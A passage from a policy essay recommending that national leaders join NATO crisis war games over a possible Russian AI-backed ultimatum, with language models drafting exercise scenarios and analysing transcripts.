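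Presidents, prime ministers and their likely deputies should take part in the exercises, because they can't learn from advisers how it feels to make these choices. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 that offer a useful model. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the designers randomly varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI. NATO could decide at random before each exercise whether the Russian machine is real, so that leaders don't learn to expect a bluff. Other people should play Russia and the hesitant allies and respond to each decision. The teams in the cyber games never got such responses.

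Panda and Reddie suggest that language models could write the false intelligence reports and sudden developments that the war games need, and could look for patterns in the transcripts afterwards. A human should still play Putin. The organisers should repeat the exercise after elections, since a newly elected leader could face the ultimatum within weeks of taking office.
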